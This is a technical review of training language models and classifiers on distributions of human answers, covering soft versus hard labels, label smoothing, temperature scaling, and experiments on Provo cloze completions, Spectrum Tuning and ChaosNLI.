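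Majority labels have an advantage over individual labels if the model's formula for turning scores into probabilities doesn't fit how people label. Adding annotators then eventually stops improving the boundary a model learns from individual labels, but continues to improve the one it learns from majority labels. The theory assumes that everyone applies the same underlying linear rule, which real annotators may not do.

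### Why one label per input can cause overconfidence

Models trained on one random label per input are often overconfident, even though this objective has the right optimum, because real datasets are finite and training usually makes several passes (epochs) over them.

If an item with true shares of 60/30/10 has only the label neutral, every epoch raises the predicted probability of neutral. A flexible network can raise it to nearly 100% on this item without changing its predictions elsewhere, which brings the loss close to zero. A less flexible network must use the same parameters for similar items with conflicting labels, so its predictions stay closer to the human distribution. With the full vote shares as the target, the loss cannot fall below 0.90, and predicting nearly 100% neutral no longer minimizes it.

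*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) shows how closely networks can fit their labels. On training photographs from ten categories, an image classifier's highest score averaged 14.6 and its second highest 0.4, a gap that means odds of more than a million to one for the top category over the second.

They also consider two overlapping categories, where an input in the overlap is equally likely to belong to either. They prove that a network that fits every training label this closely, and whose scores change little between nearby inputs, will be nearly certain that such an input has the same label as a neighbouring training example. The correct prediction is 50% for each of the two categories, but no single temperature can produce it, because raising the temperature spreads probability over all the categories, not just these two.

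Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) provide direct evidence in *Same Target, Different Basins* that repeating a label does harm. They trained an image network for 200 epochs on 80% of CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 photographs with about 50 human votes each. Each photograph had one label at a time, drawn at random from its votes, and they varied how long they kept a label before drawing another.

| New label drawn | Log loss against the vote shares |
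|---|---|
| Every epoch | 0.503 |
| Every 5 epochs | 0.546 |
| Every 10 epochs | 0.605 |
| Every 50 epochs | 0.669 |

The labels came from the same votes in every version, so the difference comes from how long the network trained on each label before a new one was drawn. Even with a new draw every 50 epochs, each photograph had four draws in total. Training on a single permanent label would probably have done worse.

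Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out that modern networks can fit their training labels very closely without getting worse at predicting labels for new inputs. In theoretical studies of simpler models, calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of parameters grows.

The explanation also fits pretraining less well than fine-tuning. Mattei and Loureiro report that language models are fairly well calibrated to the next token after pretraining, which is consistent with GPT-2's low ECE on Provo. Overconfidence from repeated labels is therefore unlikely to be the main reason GPT-2 differs from human completions.

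Fine-tuning on a small dataset for several epochs carries more risk. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that instruction tuning substantially worsened calibration to accuracy in open models. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports growing overconfidence in every language tested, even those unlikely to appear in the tuning data. Instruction tuning changes much else about a model, so these results do not show that single labels caused the miscalibration.

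### Repeating an input once per answer

Instead of using a soft label, one can turn each human answer into a separate training example. Groot and colleagues did this for Mistral, so a context with 40 answers appeared 40 times. Ten votes split 6/3/1 would become six copies labelled entailment, three labelled neutral and one labelled contradiction. If the parameters stay fixed, the average gradient over the ten copies is exactly the soft-label gradient. Ordinary fine-tuning software can therefore handle the data without a new loss function.

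In practice, repeating an input once per label differs slightly from using a soft-label loss. The parameters change between batches, so the model has changed by the time it is trained on later copies. Repetition also gives more weight to contexts with more answers. In Provo, a context with 40 answers would count about twice as much as one with 19, whereas the soft-label loss gives them equal weight.

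Individual labels also make the gradient noisier. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh give its average squared length when the label $y$ is a random vote, where $e_y$ is the hard label written as a distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|q-e_y\|^2 = \|q-p\|^2 + \Bigl(1-\sum_c p_c^2\Bigr)$$

In the running example this is 0.15 + 0.54 = 0.69, the same split as for the Brier score. The noise, 0.54, is more than three times the useful part, 0.15, but much of it averages out over the inputs in a batch. The noise is zero for inputs whose labels all agree and grows with disagreement.

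The gradient from several labels matches the gradient from the full distribution on average only if the labels are a random sample. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) shows this for distillation, in which one language model learns from another's probabilities. With 12 randomly sampled tokens per position, the gradient pointed within 4 degrees of the one from the full distribution. With the 12 most probable tokens it was off by 58 degrees, and with the top 300 it was still off by 30. By the same reasoning, discarding every word that only one person wrote distorts the target, while discarding answers at random only makes it noisier.

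Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared the methods on photographs that each had about 50 votes. Entropy correlation, in the last column, measures whether the model is more uncertain on the photographs that people disagree about.

| Training target | Log loss | KL divergence | Accuracy | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 0.510 | 0.356 | 86.9% | 0.39 |
| One random vote, redrawn every epoch | 0.505 | 0.352 | 87.0% | 0.39 |
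| Majority label | 0.728 | 0.575 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 0.473 | 85.9% | 0.21 |

Training on vote shares and training on random votes gave practically the same results, as their equal average gradients suggest. The researchers then simulated smaller datasets by drawing 5 to 50 votes per photograph. They also tested using each photograph's votes in a fixed order, one per epoch. The table gives the log loss against the full vote shares.

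| Votes per photograph | Soft label | Random vote each epoch | Votes in fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Hard labels did better in every row, and also when the researchers used a different fixed order. None of the differences is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but five training runs per setting were too few for any difference to reach significance.

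Random votes and soft labels have the same optimum, so the advantage can't come from a better target. With few votes, a network that fits the sampled shares exactly also learns their sampling error. Changing the label every epoch may make this harder. The gains were somewhat larger for photographs whose sampled shares were further from the shares among all votes, which supports this explanation, although the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.16.

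Training on hard labels also led to flatter solutions, where small changes in the parameters raise the loss less. This also happened with a fixed order, so the effect does not require randomness. The study covers one set of photographs and one main type of network, so the advantage may not carry over to language. According to *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), a 2025 study found that soft labels and separate examples for each judgement both outperformed more complex methods.

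### Words that span several tokens

For GPT-2, Groot and colleagues use the share of people who wrote each word as its target probability in the soft-label loss. The model's probability for a word is the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the loss for a word is the sum of the losses for its tokens. Only words that somebody wrote appear in the loss, but raising their total probability lowers that of all other words, because the probabilities sum to 1.

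This works less well when one answer is the beginning of another. Suppose five of ten people write "house", three "carpet" and two "car", and "carpet" consists of the tokens "car" and "pet". At the first token, the target is 50% "house" and 50% "car". Only "carpet" has a token after "car", so the loss pushes the probability of "pet" there towards 100%. A model that fitted this target perfectly would answer "carpet" half the time and never "car".

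Including the end of the word in the target solves this, much like Nair and Oh's correction for word probabilities. After "car", "pet" then gets 60% and the end of the word 40%, which gives the correct shares, 30% for "carpet" and 20% for "car". Whether a model needs this correction depends on how its tokens mark word boundaries, which *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) covers. Groot and colleagues' formula has no end-of-word term, but such overlaps are probably rare among the answers to a single context.

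### Label smoothing and temperature scaling

Label smoothing also replaces a hard label with a distribution, but it uses no extra human answers. It takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the probability and divides it equally among all $K$ labels. The target for label $c$ is $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ if $c$ is the given label and $\alpha/K$ otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and three labels, every item labelled entailment has the target 93.3/3.3/3.3, whether 60 or 100 out of 100 people chose that label. If a model predicts 90/7/3 for the disputed item, training on this target still raises its probability of entailment.

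Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, prove that the KL divergence between the true distribution and such a target has two parts, one from assigning the wrong share to the given label and one from dividing the rest wrongly among the other labels. For true shares of 60/30/10, the smoothed target's divergence is 0.50, of which 0.45 comes from the share for entailment and 0.05 from dividing the rest equally.

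An $\alpha$ of 0.6 would remove the larger part on this item, but it would also give a target of 60/20/20 to items on which all the annotators agree. No value of $\alpha$ removes the smaller part. Dividing the redistributed probability equally is a much bigger problem in next-word prediction. With 50,000 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 adds only 0.000002 to the probability of each token, so nearly all of the redistributed probability goes to tokens that no one would write.

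Label smoothing can also make it harder to tell a model's reliable predictions from its unreliable ones. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) shows that smoothing lowers the top score by an amount proportional to $\pi - 1/K$, where $\pi$ is the true probability that the top answer is right. Smoothing therefore reduces confidence most where the model is most likely to be right.

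In one study, image classifiers made predictions on a mixture of photographs and sketches. Among the most confident tenth of predictions, 1.8% were wrong without label smoothing, 5.2% with an $\alpha$ of 0.1, and 10.0% with an $\alpha$ of 0.3. These results concern errors, not human disagreement, but the CIFAR-10H results are similar. There, smoothing gave a lower log loss than majority labels, but the model's uncertainty matched people's disagreement less well (0.21 compared with 0.29). Huang and colleagues recommend smoothing to preserve calibration during instruction tuning, but they found that it helped much less in some settings.

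Temperature scaling adjusts the model's scores after training and leaves the training targets unchanged. The statistician David Cox used a version of it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularised it for neural networks. It divides all the scores by the same constant, which keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't correct the model when the model scores a wrong answer highest.

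Mattei and Loureiro show that, at the temperature that minimizes log loss, the average log loss on the data used for fitting equals the average entropy of the model's predictions. Because this condition constrains only averages, the model can still make the opposite errors described earlier on disputed and undisputed items. Temperature scaling can make use of a model's existing tendency to give more even predictions on disputed items, but it cannot add that tendency to a model that lacks it.

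### Whether the vote distribution is the correct target

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that where people legitimately disagree, the vote distribution is the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of one true answer. Classifiers already output distributions, so reducing the votes to a single label discards information the model could represent.

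They compared vote shares with majority labels on the SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI, on politeness ratings from the POPQUORN dataset, and on a subset of CIFAR-10H photographs, many of which annotators labeled differently.

| | Votes per item | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H selection | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 |

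The study reports an average reduction of 32%, but these figures give reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the other two datasets.

Singh and colleagues did not compare training on vote shares with label smoothing or temperature scaling, so part of the improvement could come from lower confidence on all items. Lower confidence may not explain all of the improvement, because the model also became better at recognising disputed items. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of its predictions and that of the votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28, though this is still weak. The researchers also trained only a small network on top of a fixed pretrained one, so their results don't show what happens when training changes a whole language model.

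Singh and colleagues wrongly claim that for votes of 60/30/10, the KL divergence with the model's distribution first, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the top answer. The divergence is 0.51 there and zero when the two distributions match. Minimising it favours a single answer only if the model cannot match the votes. The Brier score also fits their position, because it is strictly proper, like cross-entropy.

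Their main claim is right if the aim is to reproduce human judgements. But when each item has few votes, as in POPQUORN, the vote shares are a noisy estimate of the distribution of those judgements.

For other aims, the votes may be the wrong target. Pavlovic and colleagues describe a digit that its writer intended as a 7 but most observers read as a 1. A system that should recover what the writer meant needs the writer's label. Similarly, a model that should predict what the journalist wrote about the snowbound streets needs "blocked" as its target.

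## Experiments that train next-word prediction on many human completions

The earliest of these experiments gave a network two targets at once: the word the author wrote and the words people guessed. Eisape and colleagues called the method Cloze Distillation, because people's completions take the place of the second model's probabilities in ordinary distillation. For each context in the Provo Corpus, the loss is

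$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + (1-\alpha)\,(-\log q_w)$$

where $p$ is the human distribution, $q$ the model's, $w$ the author's word, and $\alpha$ a weight between 0 and 1. The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign between the two terms. This must be a slip, because it would reward the network for making the author's word less probable, and the paper's own diagram of the method has a plus.

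Apart from a constant, this is the soft-label loss with a blended target. 7% of people completed the opening about closed schools and buried cars with "blocked". With $\alpha = 0.65$, the target for "blocked" is 0.65 × 0.07 + 0.35, or about 40%, and every other answer gets 65% of its human share.

The network was the small LSTM from the reading-time comparison, which had already been trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. Eisape and colleagues tried 21 values of $\alpha$. For each value, they trained 55 copies of the network, each with a different passage held out for testing, for a total of 1,155 models.

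The average KL divergence from people's completions was 3.8 when the author's words were the only target ($\alpha = 0$), and it was lowest, at 3.6, when $\alpha = 0.65$. This is a small improvement. The LSTM had started at 3.74, and GPT-2 scored 2.30 without training on any of the completions. The researchers chose the best $\alpha$ on the same passages they report results for, so the position of the minimum may be partly luck.

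They take the minimum below 1 as a sign that the author's word still carries useful information. This is plausible, since 40 answers are a small sample and the author's word is one more example of what can follow. At $\alpha = 0.65$, the author's word counts for about as much as 20 extra answers.

The results for reading times were clearer. The correlation between the LSTM's surprisal and gaze duration rose with $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was about 0.65 or higher, adding the new surprisal values significantly improved predictions that already used the original LSTM's surprisal, word length and word frequency. The network's surprisal also became more closely tied to word frequency, as expected if it was learning people's preference for familiar words. The author's own words became slightly more probable for most values of $\alpha$. This change was measured on the same passages before and after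 training, so its significance shouldn't be judged against the variation between passages. Eisape and colleagues do judge it that way, and don't count it as significant because it was smaller than that variation.

It is odd that training on completions helps here, because the completions themselves predict gaze duration less well than several of the models do. Eisape and colleagues offer two explanations. Completions may reflect readers' expectations faithfully but include too few answers per context, so that a network can learn from them and fill in the missing detail. Or the models may capture readers' expectations better than completions do. The researchers concede that the second explanation would not account for the improvement, but they don't rule it out. Nair and Oh later found that GPT-2 loses its advantage when it is limited to as many answers as the cloze data contains, which favours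 the first explanation.

### Training GPT-2 and Mistral on the Provo answers

Groot and colleagues trained two transformers on many human completions: the smallest GPT-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters. They used 80% of the Provo passages for training and validation, and the remaining passages, about 11, for testing.

They trained GPT-2 with the soft-label loss for three epochs. They trained Mistral for four epochs with one training example per answer, using LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones.

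Two controls used only one word per context, the word the author wrote in one and people's most common answer in the other. The table gives the mean TVD to the human answers on the test passages, averaged over three training runs.

| | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| Trained on the author's words | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| Trained on the most common answers | 0.556 | 0.563 |
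| Trained on all answers | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Two groups of people | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on all the answers brought both models closer to people. The improvement was 0.057 for GPT-2 and 0.313 for Mistral, which started much further from people than GPT-2 but ended up closer. The standard deviation of the scores between runs was at most 0.006. The untrained models' scores barely changed between runs, which suggests that the test passages stayed the same, so this variation probably reflects only randomness in training and sampling. A different choice of 11 passages could change the scores by more.

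### Whose word, and how many

Training on the author's words barely improved either model. Ilia and Aziz had found the same for GPT-2, and so had Eisape and colleagues for the LSTM. The benefit of training on the human answers therefore doesn't come from adapting to the style of the Provo passages.

In the other control, training on only the most common answer gave GPT-2 89% and Mistral 80% of the improvement they got from training on all the answers. For GPT-2, the remaining difference is 0.006, about as large as the variation between runs.

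The experiment was based on the conjecture that having a single continuation per context causes the miscalibration. Both controls supply one word per context and differ only in whether it is the author's word or a person's guess. That difference accounted for nearly all of GPT-2's improvement, which fits Smith and Levy's explanation better than the conjecture.

Both models must still have spread their probability over several words, even though they were trained on only the most common answer in each context. A program that always gave people's most common answer would score only about 0.60 on Provo as a whole, and both models did better than that. This is probably because the most common answer in one context is often the second or third choice in a similar one, so the most common answers across some 1,900 training contexts can teach a model a range of plausible guesses.

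Groot and colleagues found that training on the majority answer helped mostly in restrictive contexts, where people largely agree, while training on all answers helped in both restrictive and open contexts. So the extra answers seem to help where people disagree.

The effect of the extra answers is harder to isolate for Mistral than for GPT-2. Every version of GPT-2 trained for the same number of steps, roughly 360, because the soft-label loss handles all the answers to a context at once. Mistral had a separate example for each answer, so it trained on about 77,000 examples for 9,700 steps. With one word per context and the same four epochs, it would have taken about 240 steps. Some of the 0.064 difference between Mistral's two scores may therefore come from training for forty times as many steps. Repeating each majority answer 40 times would have separated the effect of more training from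 the effect of more answers.

Groot and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on 1, 2, 4, 16 or 32 randomly chosen answers per context. The TVD fell as the number of answers rose, then levelled off at around 16, where it was nearly the same as with 32 or the full set. They did not repeat this test with Mistral because of the cost.

### Spread of the predictions after training

The average entropy of the predictions rose for one model and fell for the other. The table shows these averages in bits, estimated from 40 sampled words per context.

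| | Before training | After training on all answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.30 | 2.95 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2.15 | 3.00 |

GPT-2's predictions became more concentrated and Mistral's became more varied. Both ended with an entropy near 3 bits, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely words. The GPT-2 figures are averages of three runs. The Mistral figures are identical to three decimals in all three runs, so they probably come from a single run plotted three times.

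The researchers also measured what share of the different words people gave for a context appeared among each model's 40 samples. This share rose clearly for Mistral but hardly changed for GPT-2, so training GPT-2 on human answers mostly adjusted the probabilities of words it already produced.

Some of GPT-2's improvement could have come from sharper predictions alone. In Ilia and Aziz's experiment, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced GPT-2's TVD by 0.03 without any training, about half the reduction Groot and colleagues achieved by training on all the answers. Groot and colleagues did not include a control that changed only the temperature.

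### How close the trained models are to people

Mistral's final score of 0.499 can't be compared directly with the human-human figure of 0.443 to conclude that training closed 85% of the gap, because the two figures come from groups of different sizes. For the human-human figure, Groot and colleagues split the answers to each context in half and compared about 20 people with about 20 others. For the models, they compared 40 samples with all of the roughly 40 human answers. A perfect model would score below 0.443 just because these samples are larger.

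If the noise shrank with the square root of the group size, a perfect model would score about 0.31. The noise would actually shrink less, because many Provo answers are so rare that they appear once in one group and never in the other, whether the groups have 20 people or 40. The lowest expected score is therefore between 0.31 and 0.44. Depending on where it falls in that range, training closed 63% to 85% of the gap for Mistral and 19% to 35% for GPT-2.

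### The loss of factual accuracy

A model that has learned to vary its answers may also vary them when only one is right. To test this, Groot and colleagues took 55 questions from the WebQuestions dataset and rewrote them as unfinished sentences, such as "The first country to invade poland in ww2 was". They sampled 40 completions of each and counted exact matches with the expected answer.

| | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
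|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.2% | 59.0% |
| Trained on the author's words | 3.0% | 22.9% |
| Trained on all answers | 4.1% | 12.7% |

Mistral lost more than three quarters of its correct replies. But training on the author's words, with one continuation per context, had already reduced its share of correct replies to 22.9%. That drop is 78% of the total loss, so most of it cannot come from seeing several answers per context. The further drop to 12.7% might, but it could also come from the larger number of training steps. Groot and colleagues warn that other differences in the data or the training could be responsible.

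The wording of the test may matter too, because it used the same instruction as the training data. Before training, Mistral seems to have responded to an unfinished factual sentence as if it were a question. After thousands of examples that paired this instruction with a fragment of a news story or a novel, it may have continued the sentence as ordinary prose, where the next word could just as well be "the" or "not". In that case, it would still retain the fact that Germany invaded Poland.

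The score also measures how often a sampled reply is correct, not whether the correct answer is still the most probable one. If Mistral gave "Germany" a probability of 30% and no other word more than 10%, it would score 30% on that question even though its most probable answer was correct.

Finally, the test is small and somewhat rough. One of the three examples printed in the paper is a question about the name of Darth Vader's star destroyer, with the expected answer misspelled as "Devastor". If the test data had the same misspelling, a model that replied "Devastator" would have been marked wrong.

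### Larger models and many valid outputs

Newer studies train larger models on many valid outputs for the same prompt, though not on cloze data. They test whether this training brings models closer to distributions of human answers, and what drawbacks it has.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model on more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. The tasks include survey answers, annotators' judgements of hate speech and irony, haikus, and draws from a shuffled deck of cards. Each training sequence starts with a description of the task, usually followed by several outputs in random order, and the loss counts only the outputs. When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so it does best by matching the distribution of outputs. For later outputs it can also use the earlier ones, such as a person's previous answers in the same survey.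 Training makes only one pass over the data, which avoids the overconfidence that comes from repeating labels.

The researchers trained the pretrained versions of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) this way. They then compared the resulting models with the developers' pretrained and instruction-tuned versions on seven datasets left out of the training. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distribution, averaged over the three models.

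| | Spectrum Tuning | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| International opinion surveys | 0.086 | 0.097 | 0.236 |
| Personality questionnaire | 0.082 | 0.102 | 0.294 |
| Book preferences | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.306 |
| Opinions on political questions | 0.141 | 0.143 | 0.371 |
| Film ratings | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.114 |
| Guesses in a number game | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.121 |
| Random draws from an urn | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.156 |

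The instruction-tuned versions did worst on every dataset, which agrees with the high distances of ChatGPT and Mistral on Provo. Spectrum Tuning reduced the average divergence from the pretrained models' 0.083 to 0.069. Much of this reduction comes from the urn task, where the correct distribution can be calculated. On the other six datasets, the average fell only from 0.082 to 0.075.

These figures understate the practical difference, because the researchers rescaled each model's probabilities to add up to 1 over the valid answers. The pretrained models put only about half their probability on valid answers, compared with over 90% after Spectrum Tuning.

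In a further experiment, training started from the instruction-tuned versions instead of the pretrained ones. The average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same value the models trained from pretrained weights reached. Instruction tuning had moved the models' distributions far from human ones, and further training on varied outputs reversed the effect. A similar reversal may explain Mistral's large gain on Provo, since its TVD before training was much higher than GPT-2's.

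Spectrum Tuning also increased the number of different valid answers on 22 tasks whose answers a program can check. The researchers drew 100 outputs per task. Given only a description of the task, the Spectrum-tuned models produced an average of 36.7 different valid answers, compared with 11.7 for the instruction-tuned versions, which repeated themselves, and 5.8 for the pretrained versions, which mostly gave invalid answers. Results were mixed on open-ended chat requests, where people judged the responses. The Spectrum-tuned Gemma gave more distinct valid responses than the other two versions on one set of prompts, but did no better than the pretrained model on another, where many requests had precise conditions such as a word limit.

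### Distinct responses or simply more training data

Spectrum Tuning changes both the kind of data and the number of outputs, so it can't show the effect of extra outputs alone. In *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) varied the number directly by fine-tuning seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 randomly chosen responses per prompt. For every model, the loss on responses held back from training fell with each increase. With 16 responses, it was 0.071 to 0.161 nats per token lower than with one, depending on the model.

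Their theory explains why the benefit levels off. With $N$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, the variance of the measured training loss, for a model with fixed parameters, is

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompts}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{responses}}}{NK}$$

where $V_{\text{prompts}}$ is the variance between prompts and $V_{\text{responses}}$ the average variance between responses to the same prompt. More responses shrink only the second term. To shrink the first, one needs more prompts. GPT-2's plateau at 16 answers on Provo looks like a case of this. The training contexts come from only about 40 passages, and asking more people about the same passages can't make up for that.

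If a new prompt costs $C_p$ and another response costs $C_r$, the best number of responses under a fixed budget is

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{responses}}}{V_{\text{prompts}}} \cdot \frac{C_p}{C_r}}$$

Amin and colleagues estimated the ratio of the two variances on four datasets. For programming problems it was 1.10, so if a prompt costs ten times as much as a response, the best number of responses per prompt is about 3.3. For a set of chat dialogues the ratio was 0.12, which gives 1.1, so a second response is hardly worth collecting. In training, a second response reduced the loss by 10.1% on the programming problems and by 1.8% on the dialogues. The other two datasets had ratios between these, and their losses fell by 2.6% and 1.3%. The dataset with the highest ratio therefore benefited most, as the formula predicts, but four datasets are too few to test the formula well.

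These comparisons have the same weakness as the Mistral comparison, because a model trained on more responses per prompt is also trained on more examples. One of the study's experiments avoids this problem by using a small dataset with four paraphrases of each prompt and four valid responses.

| Training data for each item | Examples | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one response | 1 | 1.691 |
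| One prompt, four responses | 4 | 1.622 |
| Four paraphrases, each with a different response | 4 | 1.616 |
| Four paraphrases with nearly identical responses | 4 | 1.630 |
| Four paraphrases, four responses to each | 16 | 1.566 |

Amin and colleagues found that four paraphrases with nearly identical responses reduced the loss by 0.061, or 81% of the 0.075 reduction achieved with different responses. Most of the gain therefore came from having four examples instead of one, and varying the responses added a little more. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that paraphrases help only when they come with distinct responses, or its description of nearly identical ones as substantially weaker. GPT-2's results on Provo were similar, with one well-chosen word per context giving most of the benefit.

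Selecting responses at random keeps the original distribution. When Amin and colleagues instead kept the responses that a reward model scored highest, the trained model's outputs received higher rewards but were less diverse, and the model predicted held-out responses less well. Many responses in these datasets come from other language models, so a lower loss shows that a model has learned the distribution in the data, which may not match the distribution of human responses.

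### Soft and hard targets in twelve models

Groot and colleagues used a different recipe for each model, so their results don't show which recipe works better. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) compared the two recipes in the same twelve models, which had 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The training data required no human answers. Each prompt asked for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and spread.

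In the soft version, the target at each token was the exact probability of every valid continuation, including the end of the answer. Groot and colleagues' formula for GPT-2 lacks this correction. In the hard version, the models trained on numbers drawn from the distribution. Both versions worked about equally well, reducing the typical error by a factor of two to four on distributions that had not appeared in training. The hard version took about ten times as many training steps, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant when the number of steps was equal. The choice of version is therefore unlikely to explain why Mistral gained so much more than GPT-2.

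The training also affected responses to requests that don't involve numbers. Baldelli and colleagues gave the models 102 prompts asking for things such as a city, an animal or a food, and repeated each prompt 100 times. For four of the models, the table shows each model's share of distinct answers and its combined score on five tests of general ability.

| | Distinct answers: original | Soft | Hard | General ability: original | Soft | Hard |
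|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11% | 49% | 36% | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6% | 40% | 30% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36% | 19% | 18% | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 73% | 77% | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The share of distinct answers rose in eight of the twelve models under both versions, often severalfold. It fell in the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models. Nobody asked people the same 102 questions, so these results don't show whether the more varied answers match a human distribution. Some of the added variety was of little use in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. On a separate benchmark that rewards responses for being both different and good, its responses became more distinct, but its score dropped from 3.8 to 2.2 with soft targets and to 2.6 with hard ones.

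The clearest decline was in arithmetic word problems, where scores fell substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that the models learned to answer briefly because the training examples were bare numbers with no reasoning before them. Mistral's training on single words could have had a similar effect. But on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the twelve models improved slightly on average. Sorensen and colleagues also found that general abilities after Spectrum Tuning were similar to those of the pretrained models, though generally below those of the instruction-tuned ones. A model can therefore learn to vary its answers without losing most of its knowledge, and Mistral's fall from 59% to 13% probably had more to do with training for thousands of steps on one narrow request than with learning to vary its answers.

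## Experiments that train classifiers on many human votes

People's votes on a few fixed labels are less noisy than their guesses at the next word, so they are easier to compare with a model's output. But a model should match the votes only if the disagreement among them isn't just due to careless voting.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected human judgements on 500 pairs of sentences, 100 from each of five inference datasets. For each pair, 50 people moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

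They held back ten ratings per pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, roughly what ratings would look like if everybody estimated the same true value with some error. The other was a mixture that could use several bell curves. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of them the mixture used a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two models differed, the mixture nearly always predicted the held-back ratings better, so the disagreement also appeared in ratings that were not used to fit the models. In one of the divided pairs, the judgement depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

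Ratings that pile up at one end of a slider form a lopsided distribution, which two bell curves fit better than one even if the raters don't split into two opinions. The 20% may therefore include some pairs on which people broadly agreed.

To test whether people also disagree because isolated sentences leave too much open, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected ratings for pairs of single words, for the sentences containing them, and for the same sentences with a full paragraph of context. Disagreement rose with context, from an average variance of 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The advantage of the mixture over the single curve also doubled between words and sentences, which suggests that the effort of reading longer texts isn't the only cause. That effort could raise the variance, but tired raters should produce scattered ratings rather than separate clusters.

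Finally, they fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 network from Google, on each dataset and compared its probabilities with the ratings, which they had converted into labels. They used only the 289 pairs on which BERT's top label matched both the original label and the new majority label. Even on these pairs, the cross-entropy between BERT's probabilities and the human labels was 0.37, compared with 0.03 if people had drawn their labels from BERT's distribution. BERT's confidence depended mostly on the dataset. It split its probability between labels on nearly every item from one dataset and put almost all of it on one label in SNLI, whether or not people disagreed about the item.

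### Models compared with 100 votes

Nie and colleagues compared nine classifiers with the votes in ChaosNLI. All nine were trained on one label per item, and the training data for the SNLI and MNLI tests included more than 900,000 items. For a human-human baseline, the researchers collected another 100 votes per item from new people, on 200 items from each part of the dataset. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance to the original votes.

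| | αNLI | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every label | 0.321 | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| BERT-base | 0.321 | 0.235 | 0.306 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.213 | 0.221 | 0.311 |
| Second group of 100 people | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.070 |

On the MNLI items, none of the nine models did better than a baseline that gives every label equal probability. The baseline also beat every model on αNLI when measured by KL divergence. The MNLI items favor this baseline because Nie and colleagues selected them for disagreement, but the result still shows how overconfident the models were.

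Models that chose the majority label more often did not always match the distribution of votes more closely. On MNLI, the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa chose the majority label more often than the base versions, but their probabilities were slightly further from the votes.

Accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Some of this drop comes from the labels rather than the models, because the majority label is unstable when people are divided. On MNLI, the majority labels of the first and second groups matched on only 86% of items. A model that correctly predicted the label most people would choose would therefore still be marked wrong on some items.

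### Large language models

Early large language models did not improve on these classifiers. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 and several smaller instruction-tuned models on ChaosNLI. On the αNLI and SNLI items, none of them came closer to the human votes than a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. The newer GPT-3 was further from the votes than RoBERTa on all three parts of ChaosNLI.

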